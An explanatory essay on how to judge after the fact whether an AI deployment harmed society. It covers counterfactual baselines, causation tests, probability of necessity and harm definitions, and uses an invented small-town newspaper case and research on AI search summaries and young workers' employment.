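# Judging after the fact whether an AI deployment harmed society

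## What does it mean to say that an AI deployment harmed society?

Companies now release AI systems to hundreds of millions of people at once, and when something in society gets worse afterwards, people ask whether the system is to blame. They have asked this about teenagers' mental health, the hiring of young graduates, trust in elections and the survival of local newspapers. Blaming the system is an attribution, a judgement that a given deployment caused some or all of an observed harm. An attribution compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the deployment had not taken place or had taken place differently. The answer can depend on which alternative is chosen as the baseline, such as a world with no AI, with last year's model or with a safer design.

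The sentence "this system harmed society" usually runs three questions together:

1. Did the deployment cause the harm?
2. How much of the harm did it cause?
3. Was releasing the system unreasonable, given what its makers knew or could have found out at the time?

The answers can come apart in almost any combination, as an invented case about a newspaper shows.

### A newspaper closes

Eastmere is an imaginary American town of 8,000 people with one weekly paper, the *Courier*. In spring 2024 Google starts showing AI Overviews, short machine-written answers that usually appear above the ordinary search results. In spring 2026 the *Courier* closes, and the mayor blames AI Overviews.

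She has real evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe an experiment in which 1,065 American participants installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the summaries on Google's pages; a control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 times when it was shown, a fall of about 38 percent. The two groups clicked at about the same rate on searches that triggered no summary, so the summaries very likely caused the difference. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8 percent.

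Summaries appeared on about 42 percent of the searches in the experiment. If searches that lead to the *Courier* are typical, and if searches with and without summaries would otherwise produce about as many clicks, the paper lost roughly 0.42 × 0.38, or 16 percent, of its visitors from Google. If visitors from Google used to bring in $30,000 a year in advertising, the summaries cost the paper about $4,800 a year.

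Whether losing $4,800 closed the paper depends on its finances, which no experiment on search can show. Suppose the owner was already losing $60,000 a year and had told her staff that she would stop when the lease ran out in spring 2026. The *Courier* would then have closed in the same week with or without AI Overviews, so they would have cost her money without causing the closure.

Suppose instead that a supermarket chain cancelled $45,000 of advertising in 2025, leaving the *Courier* on course to make a profit of $3,000 a year. The missing search traffic turned that into a loss of $1,800, and the bank, which had lent on condition that the paper made a profit, called in the loan. The *Courier* would have survived without the summaries, so the mayor is right about the cause. She could still be wrong about how much harm they did. If the owner meant to retire in 2029 and had no buyer, the summaries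 deprived Eastmere of three years of local news, which is bad but much less so than losing a newspaper permanently.

She could also be right about both and still be wrong to condemn the release. In 2024 it was not obvious which way the effect would go. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which estimates the effect on Wikipedia, treats the direction as ambiguous beforehand because Wikipedia ranks high in the ordinary results, where it could lose clicks, but is also among the sources that the summaries cite most. People might also have searched more often once searching became easier. But Agarwal and Sen needed only about five weeks of data collection to find out, and a company that controls the search page could have run a similar comparison before launch. A judgment of the release should therefore consider what its makers could easily have learned as well as what they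 knew.

Conversely, if a company's own tests had shown that its summaries would ruin small publishers, and it launched them without considering the damage, the release may well have been unreasonable even though the *Courier* was going to close anyway when its lease ended. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was, makes it hard for people who know the outcome to judge the decision separately.

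### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The experiment and the mayor's accusation concern different kinds of question. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, separate "the effects of causes" from "the causes of effects". A researcher studying the effects of a cause asks what tends to follow from doing something, such as putting a summary at the top of a search page. A researcher studying the causes of an effect starts with something that has already happened, such as the end of the *Courier*, and asks what brought it about. Much of science deals with the effects of causes, through randomised experiments and observational studies. They argue that studying the causes of effects needs its own framing and possibly different data.

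Courts similarly distinguish between general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular person's harm. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it was open to considering it for 80. In the two cases selected for closer attention, it found that they could not establish specific causation either. Pfizer won because the women's proof fell short, but the court did not find that the drug was harmless.

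Even once the general facts are known, the individual case is much harder to judge. Dawid and Musio explain why through one of the patients, Juanita. Before she starts taking Lipitor, she can ask how likely she is to develop diabetes with the drug and without it. Good data on similar people can in principle answer both questions. Afterwards, everyone knows that she took the drug and that she has diabetes. What remains uncertain is whether the drug caused the diabetes, which depends on what would have happened to her without it, and nobody saw that. John Stuart Mill remarked in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study than the causes of effects, a warning that has gone largely unheeded according to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013).

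The usual way to make the relation precise is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. In the second version of the story, AI Overviews pass the test, since the bank would not have called in the loan without them. But the supermarket chain's decision to stop advertising also passes, because the *Courier* would have made $43,200 if the chain had kept advertising, even with the summaries in place. One closure can have several but-for causes, and the test gives no way to divide the harm among them.

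On general causation, the evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks to newspapers is strong, but the evidence that lost clicks close newspapers is thin. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks but not closures, and linking the two requires evidence about what newspapers earn and owe. Averages also hide differences between publishers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose traffic from Google search fell by a median of 10 percent year over year during eight weeks in mid-2025. One publisher reported a gain for every two that reported a decline, so an owner who knows only the average cannot tell which group her newspaper would have been in.

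### How much of the harm

Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), on a report from Northwestern University's journalism school, gives a 50 percent drop in digital traffic to local newspapers' websites, much larger than 16 percent. Applied to the *Courier*'s $30,000, that would be $15,000 a year. This figure covers every cause of lost traffic, not just AI Overviews, though the mayor might well prefer it. Some readers now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and the chatbot is a different deployment, often by a different company. Some declines also began too early for AI Overviews to have caused them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, and AI Overviews had not launched for about the first two of those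 years. The experimental figure could still be too low, because each participant took part for only two weeks, too short a time to show readers slowly losing the habit of visiting a site.

Even with the causal facts settled, the amount depends on what people were entitled to expect. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, offer a definition that brings this out. Let $u$ be how well off someone actually is, $u'$ how well off they would have been under the alternative, and $d$ a default, the level that counts as normal for them. If the action did cause the outcome, the harm relative to that alternative is

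$$\max(0, \min(d, u') - u).$$

Two people can agree on every causal fact about a deployment and still report different amounts of harm, because they use different defaults. Eastmere's local news might score 10 in the paper's good years, 6 for the thinner paper it would have had in 2026 without the summaries, and 0 after the closure. With a default of 10, the harm is 6, because other causes account for the fall from 10 to 6. But if most towns of Eastmere's size now manage with a volunteer newsletter worth 3, someone could argue that 3 is the proper default, which would make the harm 3. Better data on clicks will not settle which default is right, because that is a dispute about norms.

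### What makes a harm societal

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes harm to an individual, a collective and society. When a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against one person, that is an individual harm. When it does so to many people, their individual harms add up to a collective harm. Societal harm, in her account, is harm to an interest that everyone shares. In this example, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

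Her definition of harm as a "wrongful" setback to an interest has a drawback for judging deployments after the fact, because anyone who establishes harm in this sense has already settled part of the question of blame. To keep cause and blame apart, "harm" has to mean a setback, whether or not anyone did wrong. This matters in practice because lawful products can cause harm that adds up. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, argues that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules, which focus on technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals.

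A harm can be societal because it is spread thinly across many people. The difference in the experiment was 0.23 clicks per search, which is too small for any reader to notice. Smuha writes that people affected by such a harm either do not know it has reached them or find it too small to be worth a complaint. Because few people complain, later investigators have few records to work with.

Other harms show up only in the aggregate. One closed newspaper looks like ordinary bad luck, because American newspapers were closing steadily long before AI Overviews. Poynter (2025) counts nearly 3,500 closures over two decades, with 136 in the latest year. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that the pace then rose to nearly three a week, and that 238 US counties now have no locally based source of news. If AI summaries added to the closures, they raised a rate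 that was already high, and nobody could detect the increase by looking at Eastmere alone.

Some harms consist of damage to an institution. In Audacy's *News deserts widen as newspapers continue to close*, Medill's Tim Franklin says that places without local news see lower turnout in local elections, fewer candidates for office and more partisan voting. A weaker town council also hurts people who never read the *Courier*. Places that lose their papers may differ from others in many ways, though, so the closures may not be what lowers turnout. Smuha adds that such damage tends to appear late and to involve many parties, including the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that deploys it, and networks of organisations that use it. AI Overviews are an easier case because one company both builds and shows them.

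Researchers disagree about how to add up such harms. Smuha would reject the obvious method, summing the harm to each person, for societal harm, which she regards as more than the sum of individual interests. Beckers and colleagues start from the sum but find problems with it too. A policy that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people out of 100,000 looks much worse if all 1,000 belong to one poor minority than if they were picked at random, though the total harm is the same. The longer version of *Quantifying Harm* (2022) discusses the old puzzle that if a moderate headache counts for anything, some number of headaches outweighs a premature death. Many people refuse to accept that, but anyone who wants to count harms spread thinly across many people needs some answer to it.

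### Gross and net harm

Most AI systems that hurt some people also help others, and sometimes they help the same people they hurt. An evaluator can therefore measure gross harm, which counts only the setbacks, or net harm, which subtracts the benefits from them.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a medical example that shows how far the two can diverge. Half the patients with a certain disease die if doctors do nothing. One treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 patients in 100 survive, compared with 50 without treatment, so the net benefit is 30 lives in both cases. Yet the treatment that sometimes kills can be expected to kill 10 patients who would have recovered on their own, while saving 40 who would have died. The milder treatment kills nobody. (That count uses no treatment as the baseline.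 Beckers and colleagues define harm differently and say that the treatments harm 16 and 20 percent of patients.)

A regulator deciding whether to allow a product has good reason to look at the net figure. That figure is irrelevant to the family of one of the 10 people killed, because the 40 cures happened to other people. The gross figure is also misleading, since someone judging by it could reject a treatment that saves four times as many people as it kills. The claims that a deployment "did more good than harm" and that it "harmed thousands" can both be true.

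With AI Overviews, the losses fall on publishers, and any benefit should go mainly to people who search. Agarwal and Sen did not find that benefit. Participants who lost the summaries rated their searches about as highly as those who kept them. If that holds generally, the net harm from AI Overviews is close to the gross harm. But the ratings came from American desktop users after two weeks, and a satisfaction survey could miss small time savings.

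### False blame and false clearance

A judgement about a deployment can err by blaming it for harm it did not cause (false blame) or by clearing it of harm it did cause (false clearance). Either error can be partial. Blaming AI Overviews for the whole 50 percent fall in traffic, when they caused part of it, is false blame for the remainder. Leaving out an effect that was too slow to show up in a two-week trial is false clearance for the harm from that effect.

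False blame most visibly hurts the company, which may pay damages, lose sales or have to withdraw its product. A withdrawal also hurts users who found the product helpful. Less visibly, false blame leaves the real cause in place. If the *Courier* closed because of its lease and its loss of advertisers, a campaign against Google doesn't help the paper in the next town, which has the same problems.

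Wrongly clearing a harmful deployment leaves the people it injured to bear their own losses. It also exposes others to the same harm, since the company has no reason to change the product, and it puts any competitor that spent money on a safer design at a disadvantage. When the harm is spread thinly or is done to institutions, the people who bear the consequences of the mistake may never learn of it.

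Neither blaming the summaries by default nor clearing them by default is the cautious choice. Suppose 100 papers like the *Courier* close and 70 of them would have closed anyway. Blaming the summaries every time would be wrong for 70 papers, and clearing them every time would be wrong for the other 30. Even if good research established the figure of 30 quite firmly, each owner might still be unable to show that her paper was one of them.

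## Why can the world without the deployment not simply be observed?

The owner of a closed newspaper cannot show that hers was one of the 30, because nobody can run 2026 twice and see how the same paper does without AI summaries. Statisticians describe this difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Take some unit $u$, which could be a person, a newspaper or a country. Let $Y_t(u)$ be what happens to it with the deployment, and $Y_c(u)$ what happens to it under some alternative. The effect of the deployment on that unit is

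$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Only one of the two outcomes, with or without the deployment, occurs, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Holland credits the framework to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), but adds that Rubin would trace the ideas back to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

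One of Holland's examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her test score shows how she does with that course, but she cannot also have spent the year on the ordinary one. Even with a light switch, comparing the room before and after the flick works only if the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, the comparison would prove very little.

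Holland describes two ways around the problem. His "scientific solution" is to assume that the unit would have behaved as it did at some other time, as with the light switch. This assumption may work well in a laboratory, but nobody can test it. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, rather than the effect on a single unit, by giving the treatment to some units and the alternative to others. Agarwal and Sen did this when they hid AI Overviews from a random group of people. They could estimate the average effect without learning what any one participant would have clicked on with the other version of the page.

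Neither solution works well for a claim about society as a whole. There is only one American society, so there is no average to take, and a before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the deployment, the country in 2026 would have looked as it did in 2022. Some claims about society break down into claims about people or newspapers, and for those a researcher can look for a comparison group. Rubin recommended randomising whenever possible, but he thought that using carefully controlled data from non-randomised studies was reasonable and necessary in many cases.

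### The choice of baseline

As Holland stresses, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. For AI deployments, the choice of alternative can greatly change the size of the effect. Suppose a country has 1,000 phone frauds a month when fraudsters have no AI, 1,300 when they have last year's voice model, and 1,500 once a company releases a better model on 1 January. A rival releases an equally capable model on 1 February. Over the year the country has 18,000 frauds.

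| Baseline | Frauds in the year under that baseline | Extra frauds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Last year's model | 15,600 | 2,400 |
| The rival's model, a month later | 17,800 | 200 |

All three answers are correct. Someone who wants to know what voice models have done to the country should use 6,000, and someone asking whether the upgrade was a mistake should use 2,400. The company will probably prefer 200, which is the right figure for deciding whether holding back alone would have helped.

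The rival can make the same calculation. With the first company's model already available, the rival's release added no frauds, so the two companies together admit to only 200 of the 2,400 frauds that the better models made possible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem in decisions about future releases. Each new model can look safe against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already on the market, while the total risk becomes unacceptable. According to the paper, developers do not consistently specify whether they use this baseline or a "pre-AI" one.

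*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in them to risk relative to competitors' models. The underlying idea, that a model should be judged by the risk it adds, is sensible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats a model that only replicates cheap existing capabilities as adding minimal risk, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking whether AI adds to the existing risks from technologies such as search engines. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator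 to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

The figure of 200 also depends on what the rival would have done. If the rival hurried its release because of the first company's, and would otherwise have waited until 1 June, the figure rises to 1,000. The number of users matters too. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, are likely to increase as more people use risky models. Two equally capable models could therefore do more harm together than either would alone, if together they reach more people.

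### What spoils a comparison

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, evaluators have to estimate it, usually from people who did not get the system. Such people can be scarce when an AI system is widely used. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, state the formal requirement that the probability of exposure lie strictly between 0 and 1. If a company switches on a feature for all its users in the same week, it leaves nobody to compare them with. If 95 percent of people take up a product within two years, the other 5 percent probably differ from them in ways that matter, such as age, income or distrust of technology.

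Self-selection is a problem even when there are plenty of non-users. If newspapers that are short of money are the quickest to let AI write their articles, papers that use AI will close more often even if the software does them no harm, and a researcher who ignores this will wrongly blame the software. If well-managed papers adopt it first, their good management could hide real damage from the software.

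A system can also affect people who never use it, which is called a spillover. Suppose that 100 graduates compete for 50 jobs, and half of them use a chatbot to write their applications. The users get 30 of the jobs and the non-users get 20. Without the chatbot each group would have got 25, so it raised the users' chance of a job by 10 percentage points, entirely at the expense of the non-users. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 points, twice the true effect. Spillovers can also hide a harm. If users pick up a false rumour from a chatbot and repeat it to their friends, both groups may end up believing it equally, and a comparison would show no difference. The notation $Y_t(u)$ leaves out spillovers, because it makes a unit's outcome depend only on that unit's own treatment.

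Studies of payroll records compare more and less exposed occupations, so they can miss spillovers that reach the whole economy. Suppose AI reduces employment in customer service by 6 percent, and the people who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces employment among hairdressers by 4 percent. Comparing the two occupations shows a fall of only 2 percentage points, because the 4 percent fall common to both cancels out. If AI instead makes goods cheaper and raises demand for workers everywhere, the same comparison misses that gain and makes the net effect look worse than it is.

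Other events that coincide with a deployment can also affect the outcome. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising American interest rates faster than it had in about four decades. A comparison group corrects for a shock that hits everyone equally, but software firms were both early users of AI and unusually dependent on low interest rates. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, note that causal estimates used to guide policy are valid only if the underlying system stays the same in the meantime. That assumption is reasonable for a patient's body but much less so for an economy.

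### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Even if an investigator knew exactly what would have happened without the deployment, the but-for test could still give strange results when another cause would have done the same damage.

In overdetermination, two causes operate together and either would have been enough on its own. In one version of the *Courier*'s story, the paper was heading for a profit of $3,000, the bank would call in its loan after any loss, and AI Overviews cost the paper $4,800. If a chatbot from a different company had also cost it $4,800 that year, the paper would still have lost $1,800 with either product removed. Neither product passes the but-for test, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would clear both, even though the paper would have survived if neither had been deployed.

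The same thing happens with probabilities. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing some disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes it is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2 percent. Without one of the developers, it is still 96 percent. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total risk. A very similar case appears in the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

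In pre-emption, one cause acts before another can. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a soldier at the Somme whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. It would be absurd to deny that the gun killed him, even though he might have died anyway had it missed. The January voice model plays the same role as the machine gun for any victim whom fraudsters would otherwise have robbed in February using the rival's model.

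Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore replace the but-for test with a more flexible one. *Quantifying Harm* defines causation so that an investigator can remove the suspected cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. The shell did not kill the soldier. If one holds that fixed and takes away the bullet, he lives, so the bullet was a cause. The *Courier* is a harder case, because removing one product while holding the other's effect fixed still leaves the paper with a loss. Under the definition, the two products together caused the closure and neither was a cause by itself. This seems right but does not settle how to divide the responsibility.

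### The probability of necessity

Usually nobody knows what would have happened in the individual case, and the best available answer is a probability. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that a harm which followed exposure would not have occurred without it:

$$PN = P(\text{no harm without exposure} \mid \text{exposed and harmed}).$$

Tian and Pearl work out what data can reveal about this number when exposure is as good as random, so that the exposed would have had the same rate of harm as the unexposed if they too had gone without. Let RR be the relative risk, the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Then

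$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{1}{RR}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{no harm}\mid\text{unexposed})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{exposed})}\right).$$

Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 users of a product suffer some injury, compared with 2 in every 10,000 non-users. The relative risk is 1.5, so the probability that the product was necessary for a given user's injury is at least 1 − 1/1.5, or 1/3. The upper bound on that probability is the smaller of 1 and 0.9998/0.0003. The second number is over 3,000, so the upper bound is 1.

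This range is so wide because the rates show only the net effect. Perhaps two of the three injured users would have been injured anyway and the product injured one. Or perhaps the product injured all three but protected two others who would otherwise have been injured. Either way, there are three injuries where there would have been two, and a larger experiment would not distinguish the two possibilities. If the product never prevents the injury, only the first is possible and PN is exactly 1/3. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is plausible for a poison but much less so for a chatbot, which might calm one distressed person and upset another.

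The lower bound explains why some courts look for a doubled risk. When RR is above 2, $1 - 1/RR$ is above one half, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. But a relative risk below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not, because the true probability can be anywhere above the lower bound. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes this point.

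Zhang and colleagues give an example of an exposure that lowers the overall risk but still causes most of the harm among the people exposed to it. In one of two equally large groups, exposure raises the rate of harm from 10 to 40 percent, and in the other it lowers the rate from 80 to 10 percent. The overall rate falls from 45 to 25 percent, a relative risk of 5/9. Among 100 exposed people from each group, there are 40 cases in the first group and 10 in the second. At least 30 of the 40 would not have occurred without the exposure, so the probability that the exposure was necessary for a given case (PN) is at least 30/50, or 0.6. A company could therefore be right that its product made people safer on average, even though the product probably caused the harm to a given customer who was hurt.

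All of this assumes that exposure was as good as random. Tian and Pearl show how misleading the result can be otherwise, using an invented lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability that the drug caused his death. When patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die, so the drug seems to save lives. Combining the two sets of data shows that it killed Mr. A. Among 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users, the experiment's rate of 14 in 1,000 implies 28 deaths if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died must have been killed by the drug. It had looked safe because terminally ill patients avoided it. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers,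 but people choose their chatbots too, and an experiment and usage records could mislead in the same way if nobody combined them.

Sometimes it is not even clear that the person was exposed. In that case, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given the harm. A chatbot might have a 0.6 probability of being the cause if the victim used it. If the probability that the victim used it is only 0.7, the result drops to 0.42. Poor records of exposure can thus bring the probability that the chatbot caused the harm below one half.

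### Harms that would have come later

Greenland and Robins raise a different objection to reading $1 - 1/RR$ as the probability of causation. They call this quantity the excess fraction. It counts only people who would have escaped the harm altogether during the study period, and leaves out those who would have suffered the same harm, but later.

In their example, soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and over the next 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia where doctors would have expected 18. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25. If the radiation caused six new cases and did not affect the rest, the probability of causation is also 0.25. But if it brought every case forward by five years, it harmed all 24 soldiers and the probability of causation is 1, even though 18 of them would still have fallen ill later in the 20 years. Both explanations fit the same data, and we can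 choose between them only with biological knowledge. Using the excess fraction in court is, in their words, "biased against the plaintiff". *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls a similar confusion a common fallacy, and points out that courts count something as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later.

This matters in practice for AI because deployments may often speed up things that were already happening. If AI summaries close the *Courier* in 2026, but its owner would otherwise have retired without a successor in 2029, a study that counts closures up to 2027 finds one extra closure, while one that counts up to 2030 finds none. Greenland and Robins do not think counting every hastened case fully solves the problem, since it treats a loss of ten seconds and a loss of seventy years alike. Where timing matters, they suggest measuring it directly, for example as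 years of life lost. The equivalent for Eastmere would be years of local news lost.

### Two formal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparison with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If $U$ is how well off a person is and $U_0$ how well off they would have been under the default action, the harm is the expected value of

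$$\max(0,\ U_0 - U),$$

where the expectation covers uncertainty about $U_0$. Benefit is the same thing with the two terms swapped. They prove that the difference in expected welfare between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An experiment can measure that difference, but many combinations of benefit and harm add up to it, which is the same ambiguity as in the example of the three injured users.

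Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also want a default, but theirs is a level of welfare rather than an action, and they replace the but-for test with the more flexible definition of causation. Suppose fraudsters use the January voice model to steal $10,000 from a pensioner, and without it they would have stolen the same sum in February with the rival's model. If the default action is not to release the January model, the simple form of Richens and colleagues' definition counts the harm as one month without her money, though they offer another version for more complicated cases. Under the definition in *Quantifying Harm*, the January model caused the theft, and the harm is the whole $10,000 if the default is that she keeps her savings. This second answer better describes what happened to her, but a regulator who wants to know how much money a ban on the January model alone would have saved needs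 the first.

Either definition gives a figure for the harm to one person. Beckers and colleagues warn against simply adding these figures up for society, as they say Richens and colleagues do, because the total ignores whether the harm falls mainly on one group. They suggest keeping the sum and adding a penalty when the average harm in some identifiable group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. For example, if a product does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the average is 0.01. If all 1,000 belong to a community of 5,000, the average there is 0.2, and with a margin of 0.1 the penalty applies.

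The groups have to be listed in advance, because a critic who can choose the group after seeing the results will nearly always find one that did badly.

### How climate scientists do it

Climate scientists have only one Earth and face the same fundamental problem, but they regularly estimate how far greenhouse gases contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. They run a climate model many times with today's atmosphere and many times with the atmosphere as it would have been without human emissions. Then they count how often each set of simulations produces an event at least as extreme as the real one. If $P_1$ is the probability with emissions and $P_0$ the probability without, the fraction of the risk attributable to emissions is

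$$1 - \frac{P_0}{P_1}.$$

If a heatwave has a 4 percent chance each year in today's climate and would have a 1 percent chance without emissions, the share of the risk attributable to emissions is 0.75. In 2004, Peter Stott and two colleagues applied this approach to the European summer of 2003. They chose a temperature that only that summer had exceeded since the region's records began in 1851, and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of exceeding it.

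Since $P_1/P_0$ is a relative risk, the formula is the excess fraction again and has the same limitation. It measures how much more likely such a summer has become but does not by itself show that the summer of 2003 would have been mild without emissions.

The method relies on Holland's scientific solution, because the laws of physics are the same in the simulated world without emissions as in the real one. Scientists can also check their models against more than a century of measurements. But a simulation of the United States without chatbots would need to predict how employers, voters and teenagers would have behaved, and economists and sociologists have no model that does this reliably. The records are also short. ChatGPT is four years old, and companies replace their models so often that the records from those years cover a series of different products.

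Unlike climate scientists, AI companies can create a control group by withholding a new system from a random group of users. This can show how the system affects the people who use it, but not how it affects society as a whole, because the control group still lives in the same economy and reads the same news as everyone else.

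## Has generative AI cost young workers their jobs?

Employers were not randomly assigned access to chatbots, so economists have to compare workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it cannot. Since late 2022, employment among young Americans in the exposed occupations has fallen relative to employment in the others. Generative AI is probably part of the reason, but researchers disagree about how large a part, and some find no effect at all.

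The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The summary of its August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

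The three economists call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". A blurb for the Fortune article *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the finding more strongly, as "AI is eating entry-level work".

### Where the 19 percent comes from

The payroll company ADP handles the pay of about one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks a fixed set of ADP's client firms over five years, partly so that a firm changing its payroll provider is not mistaken for one dismissing its staff. The set running to April 2026 contains 25,000 firms, which in November 2022 employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation.

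The researchers rank more than 730 occupations by exposure, using scores from *GPTs Are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024). An occupation's score depends on how many of its tasks a language model could help complete in half the time or less. In the usual version, a task counts fully if the model alone could do this and half if the model would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5. The score measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not any employer uses it, and cannot be used to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of a rival product.

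Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the first group at the end and 110 in the second, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19.$$

Both numbers come straight from the payroll. But to read the result as the effect of AI, one has to assume that the exposed group would also have grown by 10 percent without it. Economists call this the assumption of parallel trends, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

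| Growth the exposed group would have had without AI | Shortfall due to AI |
|---|---|
| +15% | 23% |
| +10% | 19% |
| +5% | 15% |
| 0% | 11% |
| −5% | 6% |

The two groups might not have moved together even without generative AI. Home health aides are among the less exposed occupations, and demand for them rises as the population ages, with or without AI. Spillovers can also make the comparison count the same worker twice. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a less exposed job instead lowers the 89 and raises the 110.

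Some young workers who would have taken exposed jobs may be taking less exposed ones instead. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the most exposed new graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In the extreme case, where such workers account for all the growth in the less exposed group and neither group would otherwise have changed in size, the true shortfall is 11 percent.

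### Interest rates

Two economists at Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer, have made the most detailed case against blaming AI. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that rising interest rates fit the timing much better than AI does. Job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising rates that March and eventually raised them by more than 5 percentage points (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026).

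Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. It's hard to believe that by June firms across the country had reorganised their work around a six-month-old chatbot that often made things up.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring slowdown can look like a decline specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because everyone gets a year older and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with this explanation, they find that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations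 fell roughly in parallel.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. They split occupations into a more and a less rate-sensitive half and found that young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both.

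Both sides draw on 2020 research by Zens and colleagues. The Google economists cite its finding that changes in interest rates hit workers with easily automated tasks especially hard. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use its data on occupations to show the negative correlation, though they concede that the data are coarse and do not separate young workers from older ones.

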